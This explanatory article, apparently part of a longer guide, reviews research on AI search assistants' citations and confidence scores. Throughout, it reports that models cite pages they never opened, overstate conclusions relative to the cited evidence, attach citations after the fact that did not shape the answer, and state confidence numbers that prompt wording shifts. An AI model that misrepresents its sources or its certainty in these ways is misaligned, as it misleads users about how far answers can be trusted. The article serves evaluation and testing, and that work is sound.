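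The rule for matching links to sentences is a more likely source of error. It treated a link at the end of a passage as the citation for every uncited sentence before it, though the link may not have been meant to support all of them. Newer models have also replaced most of the ones tested. None of this easily explains the decline as tool calls increased, because the judge and the rules stayed the same throughout.

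*Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) offers a possible mechanism. Many deep research systems divide the work among several agents, and facts and links can get lost or distorted as the agents pass notes to one another. In three open-source systems, the agents that summarized one document at a time made mistakes in 1% to 15% of the sentences sampled. In Nvidia's AI-Q, the agent that summarized all the results of a search together made mistakes in 62%.

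About 85% of the errors in AI-Q's finished reports came from the main agent, which assembles the text. Roughly 31% of that agent's errors were statements its inputs did not support. The rest were citation mistakes, such as dropping a link or relying on notes that had none. A failed citation check is therefore weak evidence that the claim is false, since the system may have found a good source but failed to cite it correctly.

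### What the models of late 2026 do

Two studies from October 2026 test newer models, and both find that the models often cite pages without opening them.

*Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) examines the conclusions of research reports, where a yes-or-no judgment of whether the evidence supports a claim works badly. One report said that a new method "fundamentally resolves" a problem with training on data from several institutions. The evidence showed that the method can reduce the problem, which supports a weaker claim than the one in the report. The researchers call this *smoothing*.

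To measure it, they had one agent search the report's cited documents for evidence in favour of each conclusion and another search for evidence that limited or contradicted it. A judge model then scored the conclusion from 1 (no overstatement) to 5. These are the shares that scored 3 or more, which the team treats as materially misleading, on the largest of four question sets:

| System | Conclusions scoring 3 or more |
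|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol with web search | 27% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna with web search | 29% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 with web search | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 with web search | 60% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 93% |

The shares may be too high, because a person who scored 73 of the claims also gave 3 or more to only 62% of those the judge had flagged. People disagree with each other about overstatement too. The two annotators gave the same score to 58% of the claims. Such disagreements are far too small to explain the gap between Gemini and the GPT models.

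On the same questions, Luna opened 19% of the documents it cited and Sonnet 5 explicitly fetched 2%. Luna mostly worked from search snippets with a median length of 585 characters, which are unlikely to include a qualification from deep in a paper. The team then gave both models the full documents and told them to match the strength of each claim to the evidence. The share scoring 3 or more fell from 29% to 12% for Luna and from 61% to 25% for Sonnet 5. Neither the documents nor the instructions alone lowered the share nearly as much.

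*Retrieved but Not Read* (Walters, Chen and Toni, 2026) tested models on short questions with a single right answer, using 225 facts that had changed after the models' training ended, such as who runs a company or which club a footballer plays for. With its own web search, GPT-5.6 Luna got 93.5% of the plain questions right. Across all types of prompt, it opened no page in 53.6% of the cases where it searched, and the cited page contradicted 2.6% of its answers. The paper calls a citation unfaithful when the page contradicts the answer, but this test doesn't show whether the model used the page.

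In one case from August 2026, Luna was asked whether Alex Chriss was PayPal's chief executive. It ran one search, opened none of the 18 results, answered yes and cited an old article on PayPal's own site. Enrique Lores had taken over in March. The answer would probably pass a check for citation support, because the article was right when PayPal published it. To catch the error, the tester would also have to check the article's date.

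In most cases, reading the cited page would have exposed an outdated answer. When the prompt asked for a source, the page contradicted 27 of 33 outdated answers and 6 of 694 current ones. These counts come from short factual questions, where a contradiction is usually easy to see.

### Links that lead nowhere

A link that fails to open may once have worked, or the model may have made it up. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tried to tell these apart with the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages. They called a dead link stale if it had an archived copy and hallucinated if it didn't.

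Across ten models and agents, 5% to 18% of links were dead, and this test classified 3% to 13% as hallucinated. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in deep research mode had the highest rates of both and produced the most links, at 113 per question. Of the links from OpenAI's deep research agent, 10.1% were dead, but about two thirds of those were stale. Four of OpenAI's search models had no stale links, so all their dead links were apparently hallucinated.

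Rao and colleagues call their rates lower bounds, but the rates could be too high. The archive is missing many real pages, and the test would count any of those that have since gone offline as inventions. The rates also describe models from 2024 and 2025.

More recent results from everyday use are better. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) analysed 171,264 conversations donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. Using similar categories, it found that only 1% to 2% of cited links were hallucinated.

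Dead links are also the easiest citation failure to fix, because software can test a link without analyzing the page's content. When Rao and colleagues gave three models a link checker and let them revise their answers, confirmed dead links fell below 1% for all three. A smaller model, GPT-5 nano, also used the checker but kept proposing links that the checker had already flagged.

### One bad citation or one bad answer

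*Verified Misguidance* (Seo, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) has the largest collection of citations. It tested ten models with web search on 11,200 questions from 28 Stack Exchange communities, on subjects from medicine to personal finance. A judge model scored 761,495 pairs of sentences and cited pages on a five-point scale. Of these, 30.6% scored 2 or lower, meaning that the sentence distorted the page or, more often, had no basis in it. Failure rates for individual models ranged from 12.3% to 44.9%.

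The same team scored whether each source was suitable for the subject. A personal blog, for example, would fail on a medical question. Only 8.0% of GPT-5's sources were unsuitable, but 42.3% of its citations failed the support check. Claude Haiku failed the support check least often, but 30.1% of its sources were unsuitable. Scored on support alone, Claude Haiku would rank far ahead, even though it was often describing a poor source accurately.

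Even when a small share of citations fail, most answers can contain at least one failure. For Claude Sonnet, 13.1% of citations did not support the claim, but answers averaged 12.7 citations, and 62.9% of answers contained at least one failure. If failures were independent, about 83% of answers would contain one, so here too the failures seem to cluster in the same answers.

For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (EBU, 2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC, journalists at 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed more than 3,000 answers that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave to news questions. They found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers and serious sourcing problems in 31%, according to AIB's *AI assistants misrepresent news content, says major study*, which carries the EBU's announcement. The sourcing problems included missing,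 misleading and incorrect attributions.

Gemini had significant issues in 76% of its answers, largely because of poor sourcing, according to the EBU. The full report describes improvement since an earlier BBC study but includes a warning against comparing the two sets of results directly. Professional journalists probably judge news better than a language model does, and they also hold their own outlets' work to a standard many readers would not apply.

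### Why published rates differ so much

Failure rates in these studies run from under 3% to over 90%, mostly because the researchers counted different things:

| Study | Unit | What counts as a failure | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walters and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Luna | Answer | The cited page contradicts it | 2.6% |
| Xu and colleagues | Claim | The cited pages conflict with it or do not mention it | 11.0% |
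| Seo and colleagues | Citation | The sentence distorts the page or has no basis in it | 12–45% |
| Onweller and colleagues, leading models | Claim and citation | The page contradicts the facts, omits them or leaves them uncertain | 23–61% |
| EBU | Whole answer | Serious sourcing problem | 31% |
| Singha Roy and colleagues | Conclusion | Materially stronger than the cited evidence | 23–93% |

Much of the spread comes from how strictly "support" is defined. In the AI Overviews audit, a cited page directly contradicted 2.7% of claims, close to the 2.6% for Luna's answers. The audit's figure rises to 11.0% when it also counts claims that the cited pages disagree on or don't address. When a conclusion must also match the strength of the evidence, even the best system fails more than a fifth of the time.

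The reported failure rate also depends on which pages the checker may use. A study that accepts any cited page will report far fewer failures than one that accepts only the citation nearest the claim. Amani and colleagues found that the citation directly after a claim supported it only 30% to 46% of the time, though other citations in the same answer supported many of the remaining claims. On ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, a further 14% to 53% of claims had support only in search results that the answer never cited.

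Unreachable pages can change the measured rate of unsupported citations more than any difference between models. Seo and colleagues collected 1,271,046 citation pairs but could judge only about 60% of them, mainly because many sites block crawlers. In 30.6% of the pairs they judged, the source did not support the sentence. If every other citation supported its sentence, the overall rate would be 18%, and if none did, it would be 58%. The team describes its rates as lower bounds because the blocked sites are often forums, which tend to be weaker sources. That is a fair argument about whether a source is suitable, but it is less convincing about whether the source supports the claim, since a forum post can contain exactly what it is cited for.

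The studies also used different kinds of questions. About half of the queries in the Google audit were about sports, where a claim is often a score or a date. Onweller and colleagues chose questions that need many sources. *We Compared Eight AI Search Engines. They're All Bad at Citing News* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2025) tested whether AI search tools could identify and cite news articles. The tools answered more than 60% of the queries incorrectly, and over half of the responses from Gemini and Grok 3 cited invented or broken links, according to Search Engine Land. Finding one particular article is a hard task, and the result does not carry over to general questions.

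None of these samples closely resembles what a local history desk handles, where the sources are small-town pages and scanned newspapers, so the librarian would learn more from checking 71 answers to visitors' own questions than from any row of the table.

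## Testing whether the answer came from the cited source

A citation can pass every test of support even if the model never used the page. The town's page in the bridge example does give 1931, but the model already had the year from training. Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful only if it meets three conditions:

1. The system retrieved the document for this question.
2. The document supports the claim.
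3. The document causally affected the claim.

A record of what the system retrieved shows whether it retrieved the cited page, and comparing the claim with the page shows whether the page supports it. Finding out whether the page contributed to the answer takes an experiment, because the finished answer looks the same either way.

### Removing or editing the page

The simplest experiment is to take the page away and ask again. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) turns this into a score: the probability of the claim with the document present, minus its probability with the document removed. If an assistant says the bridge opened in 1931 in 95 of 100 runs with the town's page and in 90 of 100 without it, the page scores 0.05. (These counts are invented.)

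A low score doesn't prove that the model didn't use the page, because a model that used it may also be able to answer from its training when the page is removed. Similarly, if two retrieved pages give the same year, removing either one leaves the other, so both appear to have had no effect.

Editing the page avoids part of this problem. The tester changes 1931 to 1932 on the page and nothing else. If the answer changes to 1932, the page can override what the model learned in training. If the answer stays at 1931 and still cites the page, the page no longer supports it. Wallat and colleagues list sensitivity to such edits among the requirements for a faithful citation, but they did not test it. They thought current methods could not show whether a model that keeps its answer after an edit has switched to other evidence or to memory.

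Both experiments need repeated runs because citations vary by chance. In *CITECHOICE*, Selvam and Ghosh (2026) saved the complete search transcripts of an agent built on GPT-5.4 and had the model write its answers again from the same text. Whether the model cited a particular page changed in 15% of cases. A tester who removed a page, ran the question once and saw a citation disappear could easily mistake this variation for an effect of the removal.

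*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) removed news articles one at a time from the input of a small forecasting model, 1,303 times in total. It also reran the original prompts unchanged to account for chance. How much the forecast changed was only weakly related to how much the written reasoning changed, with a rank correlation of 0.215 (1 would be perfect agreement). Someone reading the reasoning would have had trouble telling which articles had changed the forecast.

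In one example from *ProvenAI* (Faizan and Alharthi, 2026), a model had to say whether Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood were of the same nationality. It cited the documents that contained the evidence, but removing one of them made little difference to the output, while removing any of seven uncited documents changed it noticeably.

The example is striking but weak evidence. The model has only 3 billion parameters, and the influence score counts any change in wording, even if the answer's meaning stays the same. The cut-off for "influential" is usually the median score for that question, so about half the documents will pass however little they affect the answer. The method also takes a lot of computation, with eleven runs per question for ten documents, and it was switched off when the system was evaluated on 7,405 questions.

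### The planting test

Wallat and colleagues took a different approach. If a citation reflects where the answer came from, adding an irrelevant document should not change it, provided the answer stays the same. They tested this on Command R+, a model with 104 billion parameters that the company Cohere trained to write answers with citations. The questions were 1,444 real user queries from the NaturalQuestions dataset, each with five passages from Wikipedia. The test has four steps:

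1. The model answers the question with citations.
2. The researchers copy a short cited phrase from the answer and append it to a document that the model did not cite for that phrase.
3. The model answers again with the altered document in its input.
4. The researchers check whether it now cites the altered document for the same phrase.

In one example, researchers asked Command R+ who played Apollo Creed in *Rocky*. It answered "Carl Weathers" and cited documents 1 and 2. The researchers then added the words "Carl Weathers" to the end of a passage about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address. The new answer cited the Nixon passage as well as documents 1 and 2, although the passage contains nothing about the film.

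They ran the test with three kinds of document:

| Where the researchers planted the phrase | Trials | Trials where the phrase came back in the answer | Trials where the model cited the planted document | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A random document | 1,344 | 936 | 116 | 12% |
| A relevant document the model had not cited | 702 | 476 | 273 | 57% |
| A document the model had cited for something else | 829 | 525 | 290 | 55% |

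As a check, they gave the model only the planted document. It reproduced the phrase in 14% to 21% of cases, compared with roughly 30% to 40% when it had the documents it originally cited, so most planted documents did not convey the claim by themselves. But the rate for the original documents is surprisingly low, which suggests that any change to the input can change the model's answer.

The paper's abstract says that up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness. *The Deterministic Horizon* repeats the figure as a finding about "current attributed RAG systems" (RAG is retrieval-augmented generation). Both statements claim more than the experiment showed. The 57% is the share of planted documents that the model cited, and the sources behind an ordinary answer contain no planted phrases. The test did not score the original citations. In the *Rocky* trial, for example, the model may well have taken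 the actor's name from documents 1 and 2.

The percentage also excludes every trial in which the phrase did not come back, about a third of the total. The 273 citations are 39% of all 702 trials. The highest rate comes from relevant documents, where the case for calling a citation wrong is weaker. If a passage about the *Rocky* films ends with the words "Carl Weathers", a reader might also take it as some support for the claim. The 12% rate for random documents is the cleanest measure of citing a page plainly unrelated to the question.

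The test shows that matching words can be enough to attract a citation. However, it covered only one model, in a compressed version, which cited about three of its five documents for each statement. A model that cites so freely is probably more likely to add a citation because of matching words than one that cites selectively.

### Adding a control

Some citations to a planted document might have appeared without the planted phrase. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test with a control for this, using Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a much smaller open-weight model. They ran the same input with and without the phrase and subtracted:

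attributable rate = P(cites the document | phrase planted) − P(cites the document | phrase not planted)

On one dataset, the model cited 37 of 433 unrelated documents when phrases were planted in them, and 4 of the same documents without the phrases. The planted phrases therefore account for 33 citations, or 7.6% of the documents.

For relevant documents that the model had not cited, the control is zero by design. Deleting the planted phrase restores the original input, and the software always chose the most likely next token, so the model repeats its original answer, which did not cite that document. A commercial assistant that chooses tokens partly at random would need a measured control.

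These are the attributable rates on four sets of questions:

| Dataset | Source of the passages | Planted in a relevant, uncited document | Planted in an unrelated document |
|---|---|---|---|
| NaturalQuestions | Wikipedia | 14.0% | 10.8% |
| QAMPARI | Wikipedia | 9.1% | 4.4% |
| HAGRID | Wikipedia | 14.8% | 7.6% |
| RAGTruth | Other web text | 2.9% | 2.1% |

The raw rate is misleading for documents that the model had already cited for something else. Khan and Bhuyan found that after planting, 79% to 90% of these documents appeared somewhere among the answer's citations. But the control rate was 100%, because the researchers had picked the documents for being cited, so subtracting it gives a negative result on all four datasets.

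It is less clear that this invalidates the 55% figure for Command R+, because Wallat and colleagues describe looking for a citation attached to the original phrase, which is stricter than looking anywhere in the answer. Under the stricter count, the smaller model's attributable rate for such documents was between 10.6% and 19.7%, so the effect remains but at a much lower level. The better-known 57% figure concerns uncited documents, and this control does not undermine figures of that kind.

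The gap between 57% and 14.0% on similar questions probably has two causes besides the change of model. Khan and Bhuyan kept the trials in which the phrase did not reappear. They also allowed only one citation per sentence, so a planted document had to displace the original citation, whereas Command R+ could add the planted document to its list. In one trial, the smaller model answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited the article about Ledger. When the researchers copied four words of that answer into a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model cited the summary instead, even though the Ledger article was still in the input.

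Khan and Bhuyan describe their results for Wikipedia questions as one unfaithful citation in seven, which repeats the earlier mistake. About one planted phrase in seven led the model to cite the passage containing it, but the share of ordinary citations that are unfaithful could be higher or lower. They acknowledge a more innocent explanation, which is that the model was instructed to answer only from the passages, and the passage it cited did contain the planted words. They have not checked by hand how often that explanation fits.

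### Rewarding correct answers

Developers now train search agents by rewarding correct final answers. Khan and Bhuyan found no clear evidence that this also improves citations, even though an agent that relies on good evidence should be right more often. They tested three agents that other teams had trained this way from the same Qwen model. The agents' attributable rates ranged from 1.6 points lower to 4.3 points higher than the original model's. The only statistically clear difference was for R-Search, which did 3.0 points worse on RAGTruth.

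The study could reliably detect a difference of about seven points, so it rules out a large gain but not a small one. It also gave every model the same five passages, but the agents had learned to run their own searches and might cite differently when they do. Still, the result makes sense because the reward never depends on which page the agent cites.

*Did the Model Use That?* (2026) trains a model to end its answer with a line naming the information it relied on. The researchers compare that line with the measured influence of each piece of information. The model makes an *omission* error if it leaves out something that influenced the answer, and a *false attribution* error if it names something that did not. A model that always names everything or never names anything scores 50%, so it cannot do well by citing generously. The paper reports that counterfactual training, which uses such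 comparisons, improves the statements.

### Answers from search snippets

A tester can sometimes rule out a cause without an experiment, because text that never entered the model's input during a search cannot have shaped the answer. Walters and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Luna opened no page in 53.6% of search episodes. In those episodes, a cited page could have contributed at most its title and the short snippet in the search results.

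In the PayPal case, Luna confirmed a former chief executive as the current one without opening a page. The name could have come from the user's question, from training that ended before the change, or from a search snippet. A tester could check whether the snippets were the source by replaying the search with snippets that name a different chief executive. If Luna's answer changed to match them, they were the likely source. If Luna still confirmed the former chief executive, the snippets had not determined the answer, and the citation was a post-hoc justification.

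Walters and colleagues count 2.6% of Luna's answers as having unfaithful citations. In these cases, the cited page contradicts the answer, so it doesn't support it. The citations are also unfaithful in the causal sense, because support is one of the three conditions for causal faithfulness. But the count misses cited pages that happen to agree with the answer but weren't its source, so the share of answers with causally unfaithful citations is at least 2.6%.

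The team also gave Luna and six open-weight configurations identical lists of ten search results. The proportion of episodes in which the model opened no page ranged from 2.6% for gpt-oss-120b to 76.0% for Qwen3-8B. For Luna it was 9.9%, far below its rate with OpenAI's own search tool, so how often a model answers without opening a page depends on the product as well as the model. Across all seven, 6.4% of answers based only on snippets were out of date, compared with 1.3% of answers that cited a page the model had opened.

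That comparison could partly reflect which questions led models to stop early. A smaller experiment, using 50 claims that named an athlete's former club as the current one, provides better evidence of cause and effect. When Gemma-4-31B had to find the right page in the search results, it accepted 14 of the 50 outdated claims. When the researchers put the same page directly into its input, it accepted none. For Qwen3-8B, the number fell from 16 of 49 to 8 of 49, so supplying the page removed only half of the errors. A model must open a page for the full text to affect its answer, but opening the page doesn't guarantee that the text will affect it.

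### Looking for the citation inside the model

Walters and colleagues looked at how strongly Qwen3-8B favoured each club at successive layers, the stages of computation between input and output. In the failed cases, the new club ranked above the old one early in the upper layers, but the old club overtook it in the last few. The page had therefore affected the computation without determining the answer. These measurements only describe the process, since the team did not alter the layers to see whether the answer would change.

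van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, did intervene. They studied how Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct decides whether to add a citation to a short factual answer. They ran each question twice, with a document that contained the answer and with an irrelevant one. Then they copied pieces of the model's internal activity from one run into the other, a technique called *activation patching*. If copying a piece made the model more or less likely to begin a citation, that piece had a causal role.

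Many components together affect whether the model produces a citation. Early in the network, the model matches a name in the question with the same name in the document, such as "Uganda" in the question "What is the capital of Uganda?" and the document "Kampala is the capital of Uganda". Components in the middle layers add further conditions, and later ones raise or lower the probability that the model writes the opening bracket of a citation.

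The model's internal activity at the answer word, "Kampala", was not one of the strongest influences on its decision to cite, as it should have been if that decision depended on how the model had found the answer. Van Dort and Heuss suggest that the model may decide whether to cite through a separate process that runs alongside answering. That would fit the planting results, where a few matching words moved the citation without changing the answer.

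They could also adjust the citation process. Strengthening the relevant components by a factor of 1.2 restored more than 90% of missing citations with almost no effect on the answers, and weakening a related set removed 9 of 13 unwarranted citations. But they did not map the components that produce the answer, so they cannot show that citing and answering are separate processes. The main analysis covers only one small model, with one document at a time. On questions that need several documents, the same adjustment raised the share of answers with exactly the right citations only from 0.1% to 2.4%.

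A related study, *FACTUM* (Dassen, Kotula and colleagues, 2026), suggests that an answer can draw on both the model's memory and the cited page. *FACTUM* measured internal signals in two small Llama models as they wrote citations in long reports. The signal associated with stored knowledge was stronger for supported citations than for unsupported ones. The models seem to cite best when they use both memory and the page, and in those cases removing the page is the least informative test of where the answer came from.

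Dassen and colleagues also used these signals to detect unsupported citations. For the larger model, their best detector caught 69% of them, but two thirds of its warnings were false alarms. The detector also needs access to the model's internals, which users of commercial assistants don't have.

Superficial features also affect larger models. Selvam and Ghosh took pairs of pages that supported the same fact and rewrote one page in each pair, once as plain prose and once with headings and lists. Nothing else in the transcript changed. GPT-5.4 cited the structured version 0.5 more times per answer on average, with no clear change in the total number of citations. It was unclear whether structure made the model more likely to cite the page at all. The two versions also differed somewhat in wording, so layout may not fully explain the difference. Still, a reader who treats the most-cited page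 as an answer's main source could be responding partly to its formatting.

### Three ways to attach a citation

How much a citation can reveal about an answer's origin depends on when the system chooses it:

| Design | Steps | What the citation shows about the answer's origin |
|---|---|---|
| Citing while writing | The model receives documents and writes text and citations together | The model had access to the page and may have used it |
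| Adding citations afterwards | The model writes the answer, and a second step looks for pages that support it | Nothing, unless other records show that the model saw the page |
| Selecting evidence first | The model picks passages, groups them by planned sentence, and writes each sentence from its group | The passage was part of the material for that sentence |

Wallat and colleagues describe citations added after the answer is written as unfaithful by design. But sources cited this way can support the claims better than sources cited during writing. Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025), in *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, compared the two approaches on four datasets, mostly using an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. On questions that required combining several sources, the most advanced method of citing afterwards found 75% of the expected sources, while its counterpart that cited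 during writing found 37%. Averaged over all datasets and methods, human judges found every claim properly backed in 78% of answers cited afterwards and 69% of answers cited during writing. On a fact-checking dataset, citing during writing was more accurate but covered far fewer sources.

For high-stakes work such as medicine and law, Saxena and colleagues recommend adding citations after the answer is generated. Wallat and colleagues consider faithfulness most important in those same fields. Both positions follow from the evidence they use, since the comparison measured whether pages supported the text but did not test where the text came from.

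Citing while writing is practical because it needs only one call to the model. *Citation Failure in LLMs* (Buchmann and Gurevych, 2025) tested 18 models this way and counted only the questions each model answered correctly, so that wrong answers would not look like citation problems. When one document was enough, GPT-5.2 cited it essentially every time. When it had to combine facts from two to four documents, it cited 87% of the documents it needed.

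Selecting evidence before writing takes several calls to the model. According to *LAQuer* (2025), which uses this method, the model first highlights relevant passages, then groups them into a plan with one group per sentence, and finally writes each sentence from its group and the sentences before it. This procedure produces the citation along with the sentence, so the system does not have to guess it later. *Attribute First, then Generate* (2024), which introduced the method, reports that its much shorter citations cut the time people spent fact-checking by almost half.

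This is the best of the three designs for showing origin, but it doesn't guarantee a faithful citation. A model that learned 1931 in training can highlight a passage that agrees and ignore one that gives 1932. Command R+ also predicts which documents to cite before it writes, but planted phrases still attracted citations. A tester still has to edit the selected passage and see whether the sentence changes.

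### When a supporting source is enough

If the cited page supports a claim, it may seem unnecessary to test whether the model found the claim there. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (2023) makes this objection more precise by distinguishing two kinds of attribution. A *corroborative* attribution is a source that supports a statement, and it would support the same statement equally well if another model had written it. A *contributive* attribution identifies something that helped a particular model produce the statement.

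Buchmann and Gurevych accept the corroborative view and ask models to cite a relevant document even for facts learned in training. Wallat and colleagues would have the model either omit the citation for such facts or name its own memory as the source. The first policy is better for someone checking a single claim, because the plaque writer can open the cited page and find the year. The label "model memory" is more honest, but it gives the plaque writer no way to check the year.

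The objection holds if the user reads the page and judges the claim by what it says, but not if the user judges the answer by the source's reputation. Suppose local-history pages give the right year 95% of the time, and an assistant takes each answer from one such page. About 5 in 100 answers will be wrong, and a user who trusts the pages will trust the answers about the right amount.

Suppose another assistant answers from memory first, getting 70 of 100 questions right, and shows an answer only if it can find a page with the same year. It finds a page for all 70 correct years and for 12 of the 30 wrong ones, because a few pages contain the same mistakes. The user sees 82 answers, all fully supported by their cited pages, but 12 (15%) are wrong. All these figures are invented. A support check would give both assistants a perfect score, but the second has three times the error rate because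 it selects pages that match its answers, even when those answers are wrong.

Faithful citations don't remove this problem entirely. A report could mislead even if every document it cites is a genuine source of its conclusions, because the search that found those documents can be selective. *Search Shapes Conclusions* (2026) points out that what a research agent finds early affects what it searches for next and when it stops. The paper compared the overall direction of the evidence in the documents an agent read with that of all the available documents. Correcting for how the agent chose its documents brought the estimate 9.2% closer to the full set on questions from medical reviews, and up to 60.1% closer on the records of a public research agent.

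The objection also fails when the user needs to know what will happen after a source changes. *The Deterministic Horizon* gives the example of a compliance assistant that cites paragraph 7 of a document for a ruling. If the organization rewrites that paragraph, it needs the assistant's rulings to change accordingly. Checking that the old paragraph supported the old ruling doesn't show whether they will, and Qwen3-8B's answers about athletes' clubs show that a model can keep an outdated answer even with the current page in its input. Before relying on the assistant, the organization could put the revised paragraph into a test copy of the document, ask the same questions several times with each version, and count how often the rulings match the version supplied.

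## Finding out where a confidence score comes from

The bridge answer came with the words "90% confident". A user can't tell from that number how the product arrived at it, and different methods can give very different numbers for the same answer. Here are four scores for "1931", all invented:

| Method | What the software does | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | Multiplies the probabilities the model gave to the answer's tokens | 76% |
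| Stated confidence | Asks the model for a number | 90% |
| Agreement | Asks the question ten times and counts matching answers | 60% |
| Checking model | Asks a model whether the answer is true | 82% |

All four can be correct at once, because each measures something different.

### The probability of the answer's words

A language model computes a probability for every token it writes, so a score based on these probabilities takes almost no extra computation. Suppose the model writes the year 1931 as two tokens, "19" with probability 0.95 and "31" with probability 0.80. Multiplying them gives a score of 0.76. Longer answers tend to score lower because each extra token usually multiplies the score by another number below 1. Researchers often correct for this by averaging the logarithms of the probabilities and converting the result back to a probability, which here gives √0.76, or about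 0.87. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) write in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* that this correction has had some success in practice but has little theoretical justification.

The score measures the probability the model gave to the exact tokens in its answer, so it reflects uncertainty about wording as well as uncertainty about the fact. If the model is equally likely to write "It opened in 1931" and "The bridge opened in 1931", neither sentence can score above 50%, even if the model always gives the same year.

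An answer's token probability also depends on the text before it. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, tested five open models on four sets of questions. They kept each answer and its stated confidence fixed and changed only the context in which they read the token probability. In 8 of the 20 combinations of model and question set, this reversed which score looked better calibrated, the stated confidence or the token probability.

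This dependence could be a particular problem for models that reason before answering. If the reasoning trace ends with "so the year is 1931", the model will almost certainly write 1931 in its answer, however many other years it considered. The token probability may then measure little more than copying. Training can also distort the score. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Calibration in Large Language Model Long-Form Question Answering* (2026) found that training models to follow instructions pushes token probabilities towards the extremes, which makes them a less reliable measure of uncertainty.

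### A number the model states

Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) note in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* that most deployed models don't reveal their token probabilities. Developers therefore often ask the model to state its confidence as a number instead. In an early example from *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (2022), GPT-3 correctly answered 897 when asked for 952 − 55 and put its confidence at 61%.

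Like the rest of the answer, a confidence score can vary between runs. If the model writes 90 in 50% of runs, 95 in 30% and 80 in 20%, its average score is 89.5, but a user sees only one of the three.

A stated confidence score can contain information about the answer, but it also reflects habits from training and the wording of the request. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) report average stated confidence of about 88% for the instruction-trained versions of two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They also got models to state widely different confidence on the same questions by adding short notes to the prompt. A product's hidden instructions could shift the score in the same way.

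### Agreement among repeated answers

The software can also run the same question several times and compare the answers. In the bridge example, six answers are 1931, three are 1932 and one is 1929, so agreement on 1931 is 60%. Each run starts again from the question, so this score can reflect uncertainty that the token probability misses, such as when the reasoning could have led to a different year.

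To count agreement, the software has to recognize answers that mean the same thing. "1931" and "It opened in 1931" are different strings of text but the same answer. Farquhar and colleagues' *semantic entropy* handles this in three steps:

1. Sample several answers to the question. The team used ten.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, which a language model judges.
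3. Calculate −Σ *p* ln *p*, where *p* is the share of answers in each group.

For shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the result is 0.90. If the other four answers had each been a different year, it would be 1.23, even though 60% of the answers would still be 1931. If all ten answers were 1931, it would be 0. Without the grouping step, ten different wordings of "1931" would score 2.30, the maximum for ten answers. The team's main version also uses token probabilities, but this simpler version, which needs only the answers, performed about as well.

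Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, semantic entropy rated a randomly chosen right answer as more certain than a randomly chosen wrong one 79% of the time. The figure was 69% for entropy without grouping and 70% for asking the model whether its answer was true. The models in that comparison are now several generations old.

The method works best on errors that change from run to run. For example, when the researchers asked a model which protein variant the cancer drug sotorasib targets, it sometimes named the right one and sometimes a wrong one. The method can also group answers incorrectly. When asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, a model answered "1998" in one run and "1 October 1998" in others. The software counted these as different meanings and flagged a correct answer.

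A single percentage for a long answer would hide which claim was in doubt, so the software has to score each claim separately. Farquhar and colleagues did this for 150 claims in biographies written by GPT-4. For each claim, they had a model write questions that the claim would answer, sampled three new answers to each question, and compared these with the original claim. This takes a lot of computation for one paragraph.

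An agreement score can't reveal a mistake that the model makes every time. Li, He and colleagues sampled ten answers per question from Llama-3-8B in *From Sampling to Cognition* (2026). On some questions that the model never got right, its wrong answers varied, and on others they were all the same. The researchers call the second kind "stably wrong", and an agreement score would give those answers close to 100%. If an assistant has web search, a repeated mistake need not come from training, because all ten runs may retrieve the same mistaken page and repeat its error.

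### A checking model

Another way to get a score is to show a model the question and answer and ask whether the answer is correct. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) compares the probabilities of "True" and "False" as the model's next token. If "True" has a probability of 0.72 and "False" 0.16, with the rest spread over other tokens, the score is 0.72/(0.72 + 0.16), or 82%. The paper uses the same model that gave the answer, but a separate model can also judge it.

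A separate checker may catch errors that the first model makes consistently. But its score reflects only its own assessment, and if both models learned 1931 from the same faulty page, the checker won't catch the error. Some checkers are small programs that predict errors from the first model's internal activity. Farquhar and colleagues trained one as a comparison, and it did worse on questions unlike those in its training.

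Products seldom tell users which kind of confidence score they show. Even Google's reference page for developers doesn't explain how Google calculates its score for whether a source supports a claim. The same page defines a second score, also between 0 and 1, for how likely a web search is to help with the question. A label such as "confidence: 0.9" could refer to either of these or to the chance that the answer is right.

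A tester can sometimes rule out a method of calculating the score without seeing how the assistant works internally. If the assistant answers 1931 in only six of ten runs but shows "90%" every time, the score does not measure agreement between runs.

### How a model produces the stated number

The stated number is the least transparent of the four because no formula defines it. Two studies from March 2026 looked for its source inside open-weight models.

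Kumaran and colleagues at Google DeepMind mainly studied the company's model Gemma 3 27B. They showed it a question with its own earlier answer, then asked it to rate the answer on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain". They wanted to know whether the model works out its confidence only when asked for it, or has already done so by the end of the answer.

The researchers studied the model's activity at the line break immediately after the answer. A language model processes text in order, so this activity can't depend on the request for a rating, which comes later. They copied the activity from a question with a low rating into the run for a question with a high rating. The rating fell, although the question and answer stayed the same. Copying between two questions with high ratings had no such effect, so the activity at the line break seems to include an assessment of the answer.

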